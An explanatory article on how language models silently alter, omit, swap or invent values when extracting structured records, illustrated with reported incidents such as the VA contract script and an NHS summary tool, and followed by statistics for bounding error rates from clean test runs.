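# Checking that a language model copies values correctly when it turns free text into records

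## What a silent value change is, and why format checks miss it

Information extraction means filling in database fields, such as a name, age, date or amount, from free text. Programmers long did this with rules written by hand for each kind of document. Large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, don't need such rules, so the same model can process invoices, clinic letters and newspaper reports. In *Structured data extraction from unstructured content using LLM schemas*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected that no other use of these models was worth more commercially.

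The records a language model produces are nearly always well formed, but some contain wrong values. A *silent value change* is a wrong value in a well-formed record that raises no error message. For example, a database will accept a wrong age or name as long as the age is a number and the name is a string of letters.

### From a notice to a record

Suppose a neighbourhood newsletter prints this notice:

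> Maria Lindqvist-Okafor, 47, moved into 12 Mill Lane on 3 April 2026 with her son Daniel Okafor Jr., 14, and her sister Marta, 41.

A housing office wants all three people in its register. The notice is the *source text*. It goes to the model inside a *prompt*, together with an instruction; Willison's was "extract people mentioned in this article". With the prompt goes a *schema*, the formal description of which fields a record must have and of what type. The office's schema has five fields per person: a name (text), an age (a whole number from 0 to 120), a birth date (a date, or `null`, the marker for "no value"), a relation to the first person named (one of a fixed list) and a moving-in date. The model writes its answer in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs each field with its value:

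`{"name": "Maria Lindqvist-Okafor", "age": 47, "birth_date": null, "relation": "self", "moved_in": "2026-04-03"}`

An ordinary program then parses the JSON, turning the characters back into numbers, dates and strings, and stores each person's record as a row. Willison ran the whole process, from news page to database table, with a few commands, none of which compares the table with the articles.

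For the notice, the correct result is this:

| Name | Age | Birth date | Relation | Moved in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lindqvist-Okafor | 47 | null | self | 2026-04-03 |
| Daniel Okafor Jr. | 14 | null | son | 2026-04-03 |
| Marta | 41 | null | sister | 2026-04-03 |

The missing street address is not an error, because the schema has no field for it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, has a similar example. John Smith sends an email asking for a product demonstration next Tuesday at 2pm. The resulting record holds his name, his email address, the plan he is interested in and the fact that he wants a demonstration. It omits the appointment time because the schema has no field for that either.

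### Four kinds of error

The same notice can go wrong in four ways.

| Kind | What happens | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | A value in the text comes out changed | Maria's age is 74 |
| Omission | A value, or part of one, goes missing | Daniel's name is "Daniel Okafor" |
| Swap | A value lands in the wrong field or with the wrong person | Daniel is 41 and Marta is 14 |
| Invention | A value appears for which the text gives no support | Maria's birth date is 1978-06-12 |

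These changes differ in how easily a reader would notice them. The lost "Jr." looks trivial, but the register may now attach the boy's record to his father, who is presumably also named Daniel Okafor. After the swap, a clerk who searched the notice for each value in the output would still find them all. The notice gives no exact birth date, but the invented one, 12 June 1978, agrees with the age, since someone aged 47 on 3 April 2026 was born between 4 April 1978 and 3 April 1979.

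*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of these errors in real output. A meeting transcript gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years", but a model changed it to "25 to 35". In another case, a model invented a detail, writing "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". Both errors passed every format check.

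### What does not count as an error

The notice has "3 April 2026" and the record has "2026-04-03", which is the same date in a different format. Rewriting a value into a standard form is called *normalisation*, and databases need it. It is legitimate when it follows a rule that someone fixed beforehand and that gives every careful reader the same answer. The same output can be correct or wrong depending on the rule. If the office had decided to store all names without suffixes, "Daniel Okafor" would be correct.

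Scoring software is often cruder than this. Singh and colleagues use strict matching, which scores "United States" in a nationality field as zero when the accepted answer is "American". They acknowledge that this method over-penalises equivalents such as "USA" and "United States". An error count may therefore include some harmless differences of form.

Other disagreements come from the source text itself. The notice doesn't give Marta's surname. One reader might record it as Lindqvist, but another would object that she could have taken a married name. If the newsletter had printed the date as 3/4/2026, a British reader would take it as 3 April and an American reader as March 4. A convention can settle the order when careful reading can't. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), a benchmark built from workplace emails, fixes it as day, month, year in its schema for support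 tickets. Where no convention exists, the honest options are `null` or a note for a human, and counting either reading as a model error would be unfair.

### Why all four errors pass the format checks

*Schema validation* happens after the model has finished. A program checks whether the record has every required field, whether each value has the right type, and whether it meets any other conditions in the schema. All four wrong outputs pass because 74 is a whole number between 0 and 120, "Daniel Okafor" is text, 41 and 14 are both allowed ages, and 1978-06-12 is a date.

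Stricter format conditions can still miss silent value changes. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists the conditions developers can impose: a pattern that a string must match, a standard format such as a date or an email address, a minimum and maximum for numbers, and a list of allowed values. None of these compares a value with the source text, or one person's age with another's. Lowering the maximum age to 70 would prevent Maria's age from being recorded as 74, but it would also reject the correct age of every resident over 70. The date pattern in Tenckhoff and colleagues' support tickets requires two digits, a dot, two digits, a dot and four digits, so it accepts both 05.10.2023 and 10.05.2023, and would even accept the impossible date 99.99.2023.

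*Constrained decoding* acts earlier, while the model is writing. A model writes its answer one *token* at a time. A token is a short run of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI described how software constrains that choice. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After each token, it works out which tokens could come next under those rules and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Once the model has written `"age":`, the rules exclude letters but allow a 7 as readily as a 4, because the software builds the grammar from the schema alone and doesn't use the notice.

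The companies that sell structured output do not claim that it makes the values correct. OpenAI reported a perfect score for schema-following in its own tests but said on the same page that the model may still make mistakes inside the values. Anthropic promises valid JSON, the right field types and all required fields. Google warns in *Structured outputs*, its guide for the Gemini models, that correct syntax does not guarantee correct values. When Singh and colleagues switched on constrained decoding for three models reading meeting transcripts, the share of exactly correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema in 99.97% of their text cases but matched the correct answer completely in fewer than half.

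In one respect the constraint can do harm. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required, so the model returns a value for each. Developers can allow `null` as one of the values, as the housing office did for birth dates. Had the office forgotten, the grammar would have admitted only a date in that position, and a model reading a notice without birth dates would have had to make three of them up. Two examples in Google's guide show the contrast. A recipe schema treats preparation time as optional; the recipe gives none, and the output leaves the field out. An organisation-chart schema calls for a whole-number employee ID, the prompt names four people without IDs, and the output numbers them 101 to 104. (That prompt asked the model to "generate" a chart, so the numbers are no fault there. In an extraction task they would be.)

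A model may fill in a field even when it is allowed to leave it empty. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a page of University of Maryland course notes, reports that models asked for data seldom answer that they do not know, and that the instructor had little success asking them to mark uncertain fields as unavailable. Tenckhoff and colleagues found that enforcing a schema shifted errors from structure to content. With the schema only in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 got 433 of 995 records entirely right. When the schema was also enforced, missing fields and missing values almost disappeared, but the number of entirely correct records fell to 364.

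### Why a model can change what a program would copy

A rule-based program extracts an age by finding a place in the text and copying the characters there. It may pick the wrong place, but it cannot turn 47 into 74, because copying doesn't change the characters.

A generating model has no such operation. It chooses each token using probabilities that depend partly on the source text and partly on its training. The correct token usually scores well above the alternatives. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured this margin by subtracting the highest score the model gave to any other token from the score it gave to the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the margin was typically large for tokens copied correctly. It was close to zero for errors, where another token scored about the same as the correct one or slightly higher. In one case, the model was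 copying a long random key and wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv", with every character around it correct. In another, it had to copy a passage of several sentences but stopped at the first full stop, which is roughly how "Daniel Okafor Jr." could be cut to "Daniel Okafor".

The notice spells Maria's surname "Lindqvist", but the model's margin for that spelling is likely to be thin, because in English text the letter after a q is nearly always u and "Lindquist" is a familiar American spelling. Tests with nonsense words show this pull towards usual spelling patterns. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the language ability of small models that read images, and reports its side effects. A model trained this way read "PEAEC" as "peace" and "meltiid" as "meltid". It failed on 11 of 50 such items, against 4 for a comparison model with a weaker bias towards usual spelling patterns.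 The trained model also shortened 5.04 to 5 and sometimes answered with text from the wrong part of the document.

That last fault is a swap, and a second mechanism may be involved. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of copying a string. A model can keep track of its position and fetch the item at the same place in the input, or it can look at the last few tokens it wrote, find a similar stretch in the input and write whatever follows. Experiments with small trained models suggest that they use a mixture of the two, and the second method goes wrong when similar stretches occur more than once. Leading models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on many long, repetitive strings and lists of numbers, and did worse as the repetition increased. The notice has a little of this repetition. A name is followed by a comma and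 a two-digit number three times, and "Okafor" occurs twice.

Studies show that a model can change a value it has in front of it, but not that current models copy badly in general. Wen and colleagues used deliberately repetitive lists of 200 to 500 numbers, whereas the notice has three ages. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. When asked to reproduce 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes wrote too few, and sometimes returned nothing. Most of Zhang and colleagues' tests used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and passages far longer than a surname. None of these studies measured the error rate for short names and ages, and a good model will probably get Maria's notice right nearly every time.

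### Field accuracy and record accuracy

The meaning of "nearly every time" depends on whether one counts fields or records. *Field accuracy* is the share of fields that are correct. *Record accuracy* is the share of records in which every field is correct, and it is never higher than field accuracy.

Take a system with 99.5% field accuracy and records of 20 fields. If errors strike the fields independently, a record comes out clean only when all 20 fields do:

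0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

So nearly one in ten records contains at least one wrong value. For 99% of records to be fully correct, the same system would need a field accuracy of about 99.95%, which means cutting its field error rate to a tenth of the original.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a model that confuses two people may get several fields of one record wrong. For the same number of errors, clustering leaves more records fully correct. With an average of one wrong field in every ten records, record accuracy can range from 90.0%, if no two errors share a record, to 99.5%, if every faulty record has all twenty fields wrong. Assuming independence gives a figure very near the bottom of that range.

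The drop can be much larger in real results. On Tenckhoff and colleagues' emails, GPT-4o scored 0.96 at the field level and 0.52 at the document level, even though each schema had only about five to nine values. The field-level score gives partial credit for near misses, so one wrong letter in a name barely lowers it, but the same error makes the whole record wrong at the document level.

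## Reports from systems in use

GPT-4o's wrong values in that benchmark harmed nobody, but people act on the records a working system produces, and a wrong value is discovered only if somebody notices it. Journalists have reconstructed several such cases, and one organisation has published a list of its own system's errors.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, started work at the VA on 17 March and the next day wrote a script to find contracts it could cancel. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the script and the contracts it flagged, and showed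 them to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing.

The script first gave an OpenAI model the opening 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to extract the contract number, total value and other details. In a second pass, the model used the same text to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. Lavingia used "munch" to mean cancel. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already signed up for.

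In the first pass, the model recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth about $35,000. ProPublica found two causes of wrong amounts. Sometimes the script gave the model an outdated version of the contract that contained a misleadingly large sum. At other times the text contained several figures and the model picked an irrelevant one.

Many of the amounts that ProPublica's reporters call hallucinated were not invented, judging by the reporters' own explanation. A figure that belongs to something else in the contract is a swap. A figure from an outdated version isn't an extraction error, because the model correctly copied the wrong source text. A program that searched the contract for the extracted amount would have found it in both cases and flagged nothing. Comparing the amounts with USASpending, the public database of federal spending, would have caught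 both problems, because the database held the correct amounts.

Sorting the amounts by how often each occurred would have been an easier check and needed no outside data. It would have shown about 1,100 contracts at the same price, totaling $37 billion.

It's unclear how much damage the wrong amounts did. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. But the model's stated reasons mostly concerned whether a service was "direct patient care" or whether VA staff could do the work themselves, and the reporters linked no cancellation to a wrong amount. Lavingia acknowledged the extraction errors and said VA staff later corrected them, but no count of the corrections was given. He also said no contract ended without human review, and the VA's press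 secretary described multiple reviews by contracting experts and senior staff. Many people inside the VA, however, couldn't tell who made the final decisions.

ProPublica found that the model had marked every field in one contract's record "not found", but the second pass still flagged the contract on the assumption that it covered administrative or support services. The contract was for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. A rule that sent empty records to a person would have stopped this error.

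### The London patient

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to an entry in his medical record labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from Anima Health, drafts summaries of incoming documents for doctors' practices and suggests medical codes to file them under.

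The entry dated from around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it described chest pain and shortness of breath and didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the likely cause as angina from coronary artery disease, and also listed type 2 diabetes and drugs with doses. None of this was true of him. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

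The man and a nurse found the error by chance. He had a routine blood test the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse asked about his diabetes. When he said he had none, they went through his notes together.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a staff member had spotted the mistake and begun to correct the summary, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". He stressed that Annie only makes suggestions and that a person has to review every document before filing it.

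Another NHS worker disagreed with the emphasis, saying that such human errors were "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produced completely inaccurate summaries, and that many elderly or less literate patients might never notice. Both accounts can be true, since Noble explained how this particular draft got through and the worker was concerned with how many would. If a tired reviewer misses, say, one bad draft in a hundred, a tool that writes more bad drafts will put more of them into patients' files. Noble gave no count of drafts or corrections to support the claim that the error was a "one-off".

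The British regulator lists Annie as a Class I medical device, a low-risk category, and clinicians must check the output of tools of this kind before it enters a record. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that many such tools should be in Class IIa, which has stricter controls. Anima Health has applied for that class.

The hospital's name and address read like placeholders from a template, so Annie may have had no readable document to work from, but Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. Searching the hospital's document for each diagnosis, drug and address in the summary would probably have flagged almost the whole summary. A postcode lookup would also have flagged a problem. Neither check would have prevented the final slip, because the reviewer already knew the draft was wrong. The practice needed software that kept a draft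 out of the patient's file until someone had approved that exact version.

### OpenSanctions

OpenSanctions publishes a database of people and companies under sanctions, along with politicians and others whom banks must screen their customers for. A wrong name in the database can hide a listed person or cast suspicion on someone else. In its review of 2025, OpenSanctions warned that one small error could have "catastrophic consequences".

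OpenSanctions uses language models to extract data from the press releases and notices in which regulators announce fines and settlements. Its *Launching our enforcements collection* describes seven datasets produced this way, with more than 20,000 entries, and states a policy of having a person review all model-extracted data before publication. The reviewer sees the source text and the extracted record side by side, corrects the record if necessary and then accepts it.

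OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* lists the errors that reviewers find. Most records were entirely or mostly correct, but the model sometimes dropped "jr" from a name, as in the example of Daniel Okafor Jr. When one article didn't name its suspect, the model created a person with a placeholder name, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave out unnamed people. In another record, it invented a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship. It also missed the name a company did business under in an otherwise correct record.

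A simple text search would catch only some of these errors. It would flag the invented birth date, which appears nowhere in the press release, but miss the shortened name, because "Daniel Okafor" is part of "Daniel Okafor Jr." To find that error or the missing business name, a reader has to check the source text for what the record left out.

OpenSanctions has since put models to more uses, with safeguards that vary by task. Its developer guide, *Name cleaning*, covers messy entries such as "THE NATIONAL BANK PLC (FORMERLY AL RAFAH MICROFINANCE BANK)". A model proposes how to split the entry into a current and a former name, and the database keeps the regulator's original wording until a reviewer accepts the proposal. For sanctions lists, the developers don't use a model, preferring fixed rules and cleaning by hand.

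The same guide reports a test of the prompt on 47 examples. Used directly, as in the live system, the prompt scored about 39 out of 47 points, including partial credit. That would be a low score for copying alone, but the model must also judge which names are aliases and which are former names.

OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) introduced PoliLoom, a tool that extracts politicians' birth dates and offices from Wikipedia articles. Volunteers see each value beside its source and accept or reject it. In the project's forum thread, OpenSanctions' *PoliLoom*, one volunteer reported that when an article gives a birth year as "1972 or 1973", the tool mostly returns 1972. Searching the article for that year would find it, but the record omits the uncertainty. The developer thought it would be better to extract nothing in such cases.

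The same volunteer found a birth year, 1938, that the article didn't seem to contain. The developer explained that the model had read it in a short description that Wikipedia's desktop pages hide. A careful volunteer could easily have rejected the year as an invention. Side-by-side review therefore works only if the reviewer sees the same text the model read.

OpenSanctions has begun to reduce human review in a different task, merging duplicate records. Staff used to decide every doubtful pair by hand. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model proposes a decision and a second looks for reasons to distrust it. A person sees the pair only if the two disagree, so an error that both models make would go unnoticed. In one case, the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician with matching names and birth months. The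 second flagged that one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation and the other in the Gansu delegation, and the pair went to a human.

### Two cases reported in 2026

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a McMaster University researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026) described the refusal in a newspaper advice column. The department held that Adé's duties didn't match the work experience she had claimed. According to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, haroldbasset's short summary of the *Toronto Star*'s reporting, an AI assistant had invented the mismatch by describing her work as "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels.

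New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that, according to the department, officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application and its automated tools work under human oversight. An officer who compared the description with Adé's own papers would have seen the error at once. The error came to light because refused applicants receive written reasons. If the AI assistant had added a false detail that helped an applicant, the applicant would have been best placed to notice it but would have had no reason to complain.

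The other case concerns a single yes-or-no field. In autumn 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to pick out recruits with police experience, who take a shorter training course. The tool also picked recruits without that experience, and many went to field offices without proper training, according to two sources who spoke to NBC News and were cited in The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, records that ICE reportedly found the error itself, reviewed the résumés by hand and sent the recruits for more training. The tool may not have been a language model. A format check could not have caught a wrong "yes", but reading a few dozen of the "yes" résumés before assigning anyone probably would have.

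### Why the cases give no error rate

Wrong values reach live records, and some get past the people whose job is to stop them. These cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody involved published the total number of records, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

In the Veterans Affairs case, the error rate depends heavily on the number of contracts counted. Assuming all of the roughly 1,100 amounts of $34 million were wrong, the error rate is 1.4% if the script processed all 76,000 of the VA's contracts, and about half if the 1,100 all come from the list of just over 2,000 flagged contracts. Either rate could be too low, since other amounts may also have been wrong.

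Incident counts don't show how often values are copied incorrectly, because one incident can involve many records or just one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1103* covers the entire Veterans Affairs case, whereas the London case involved one patient's record. OpenSanctions counts corrections and reports that some datasets needed a handful and others hundreds. Without the number of records in each dataset, a reader can't tell whether the datasets with more corrections had higher error rates or were just larger.

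News coverage also tends to be of glaring errors that hurt someone. If Annie had got one dose slightly wrong, no screening letter would have gone out and the nurse would have had nothing to ask about. The OpenSanctions list is probably a better guide to ordinary errors. Its reviewers read every record, whether or not anyone has complained, so the list includes errors as small as a lost "jr".

Volunteers' review decisions could eventually help estimate the model's error rate. PoliLoom stores which values volunteers accept and reject, and the programme entry for a WikidataCon talk, *PoliLoom* (2025), describes the result as a "golden set" for evaluating the model. The share of rejected values wouldn't equal the error rate, because volunteers also reject correct values that are too vague to be useful and may accept wrong ones. A count of rejections also leaves out values that the model missed.

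In *Kolkhoz & Pravda*, Johan, an OpenSanctions developer, described a system that had extracted about 10,000 office holders from some 600 web pages. The team had compared samples with the source pages by hand, and they looked promising. Johan thought that altered names were "rare but not negligible" in short lists and that the risk grew with the length of the output, but had no figure for either. Johan wrote that the team would have to compare the output with a known set to say anything meaningful about quality.

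## What a test run without errors proves

Suppose a team runs its system on a *test suite* of 1,000 source texts with *gold values*, the values the team accepts as correct, and the system gets every record right. The system may still make mistakes, because a system that gets one record in 5,000 wrong would pass this test about four times in five. But a much worse system would rarely pass, so the clean run puts an upper limit on the error rate.

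### The rule of three

Let p be the share of records that the system gets wrong. A randomly chosen record is then right with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the probabilities multiply, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% error rate passes all of 100 tests 37% of the time, but all of 300 tests only 5% of the time.

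To find the ceiling, take the error rate that would make a clean run of n tests just 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% *upper confidence limit* is the highest error rate compatible with the test result at that confidence level. If the true error rate were higher, a test run without errors would happen less than one time in twenty.

There is a shortcut. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

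*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The table gives the exact limits for test suites of different sizes. Its last column shows how often a system that gets one record in 1,000 wrong would pass.

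| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Wrong records per million at the limit | Chance of passing with a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 0.005% |

So a system that passes 1,000 tests without an error could still produce up to about 3,000 wrong records in a million. At that rate, the 76,000 contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs would yield about 230 wrong records. Both figures assume that the test texts resemble the ones the system will process in use.

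The same arithmetic applies to any outcome that either happens or doesn't. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) use it in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* for software that flags AI-written text. They calculate that the software must check 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on its false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

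A system has to be much better than the target to pass such a test run reliably. A system with a true error rate of 0.03%, less than a third of the 0.1% target, would complete 2,995 tests without an error only about 41% of the time. A team that needs to show an error rate below 0.1% should therefore plan a test run that allows for a few errors, unless its system is very good.

### What 95% confidence means

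The 95% means that, whatever a system's true error rate, at least 95% of test runs will produce an upper limit at or above it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly misread such a figure as the probability that the true value lies within the stated range. After 1,000 tests without errors, the probability that the error rate is below 0.3% is not necessarily 95%, and even a rate below 0.3% may be unsafe.

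Suppose a buyer tests 100 extraction products on 1,000 records each, and a product passes if it makes no errors. Ninety products get 0.3% of records wrong, which is just above the limit, and ten get 0.01% wrong. Four or five of the weaker products will pass by luck, along with nine of the ten better ones. About a third of the products that pass therefore have an error rate above the limit. The method worked as designed, since only 5% of the weaker products passed, but those products outnumbered the better ones nine to one.

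Background knowledge can also suggest that the rule of three gives too high a limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate, which seems far too pessimistic if the two agents are similar.

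Winkler and colleagues turned that expectation into a *prior*, a probability distribution for the risk before anyone sees the data. Its average was 0.15%, the old agent's rate, with a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. After they updated it with the data from the 167 patients, there was a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.11%.

People usually want that kind of statement from a test, but it depends on the prior. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to represent ignorance. Winkler and colleagues applied them to a case with no events in 167 patients and found that the 95% point ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%. They conclude that analysts should choose a prior carefully and report the whole resulting distribution. This is good advice for a team making its own decisions, but a supplier of extraction software could choose an optimistic prior and get a flattering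 figure. The confidence limit needs no prior, so it is the better number to show a sceptical buyer.

A run without errors is also poor evidence for choosing between two low error rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. A run of 520 tests without a harmful answer is 0.77 times as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards. Such a run is stronger evidence against higher rates. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 tests without a harmful answer.

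The limit also holds only if the team fixes the number of tests in advance and reports every run. A system with a 0.3% error rate passes 1,000 fresh tests about 5% of the time. If the team can try up to ten times and report only the clean run, the system will pass about 40% of the time.

### When the run contains errors

The reasoning for a clean run extends to a run with one error. For 1,000 tests, the upper limit is now the error rate at which a result of one error or none would be just 5% likely:

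(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no errors. The second is the probability of exactly one, which could occur in any of the 1,000 records. Solving the equation numerically gives p ≈ 0.47%. For k errors, the left side has a term for every number of errors from zero to k. This is the *Clopper–Pearson* method, which dates from 1934.

The table compares its limits with those from the *normal approximation*, the textbook formula behind most published error bars.

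| Errors in 1,000 tests | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson limit | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 0.43% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 1.52% |

These are one-sided limits, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves 2.5% on each side. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper end of that interval is 0.37%, so a report should specify which kind it gives.

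A team that wants an error-rate limit of 0.3% needs about 1,580 tests if it allows for one error, compared with 1,000 if it allows for none. It has to choose the number before it starts. If it adds tests because an error has turned up, the length of the test run depends on the results, and Mandap and colleagues point out that this requires a different, sequential method.

If the team corrects the prompt and runs the same 1,000 tests again, a second run without errors doesn't justify a limit of 0.3%, because the team has fitted the system to those tests. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) set the same rule for filters that select documents for human review: once someone has used checked examples to improve a filter, only fresh examples can certify it.

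### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

The normal approximation rests on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title). By this theorem, the average of many independent results varies from sample to sample roughly along a bell curve. The width of the error bar is a multiple of

√(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

When a test run has no errors, the observed error rate is zero and the formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, which implies perfect certainty whether there were three tests or 3,000. Medical researchers have had the same problem with treatments that caused no serious side effects. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), the usual approximate methods cannot be applied to such studies, which commonly report no interval.

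The normal approximation still gives too low a limit when there are a few errors. With one error in 1,000 tests, it gives a limit of 0.26%, which is lower than the correct limit for no errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% gets through 1,000 tests without an error 37% of the time, and each time the approximation gives a limit of zero. The limit is therefore too low 37% of the time, when it should be too low at most 5% of the time.

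Bowyer and colleagues measured the failure in simulations, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 test questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall may be larger for a good extraction system, because the researchers drew the accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, and few of the simulated systems were as close to perfect.

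The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, also did badly in these simulations. It draws many new samples from the test results and measures how much their averages vary. After a run with no errors, every new sample also has no errors, so the bootstrap again gives an error bar of zero width.

As replacements, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary. Those intervals are wider because they are "exact", which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain means that the coverage never falls below the stated level, though it can be higher.

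Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage is worth having when setting an upper limit on a low error rate. After 1,000 tests without errors, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.27%, but a system with that error rate would make no errors in 1,000 tests 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. The Bayesian limit is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit of about 3/n.

### What counts as one test

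The formula requires independent tests, but fields from the same document share the same causes of error. A team that checks 500 documents with 20 fields each and finds all 10,000 values correct therefore can't use n = 10,000 to claim a field error rate below 0.03%.

*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads scanned psychological questionnaires. On one type of form, 119 of the 497 wrong fields came from poor scans, including rotated and blurred ones. A single page scanned upside down can cause errors in many fields. *EviStreams* (2026), which covers extraction from medical studies, found that the model's real errors were concentrated in reports with many treatment groups and many tables.

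*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) found that when models extracted pairs of variables from research papers, 688 of 4,430 spurious results had the two variables reversed, which makes both fields wrong. Models mixed up different analyses most often in papers that used the same variables several times.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which goes back to Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965). With m fields per document and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same document, the number of checked fields has to be divided by the *design effect*:

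1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one field is wrong, each of the other fields has about a 10% chance of being wrong too. In a document with 20 fields, each error is accompanied by an average of 1.9 others. The design effect is 2.9, so the 10,000 fields provide as much information as about 3,450 independent ones. The limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.09%.

Measured correlations vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated them for two benchmarks in which groups of tasks share a source. For programming tasks from the same software project, the typical correlation was 0.037. For school maths problems made from the same template, with only details such as names and numbers changed, it was 0.74. Neither benchmark involves extraction, but the two values show how much the answer can change:

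| Correlation within a document | 10,000 clean fields are worth | 95% upper limit on the field error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.037 | 5,870 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 3,450 | 0.09% |
| 0.74 | 660 | 0.45% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% |

A run without errors can't be used to estimate the correlation, because it has no errors that could cluster. The team needs other results, such as those from an earlier version of the system that made enough mistakes to analyse. Qiu recommends a pilot study with at least 15 sources and several tasks from each. The correlation is specific to one model and one set of tasks, so a new model may need a new estimate.

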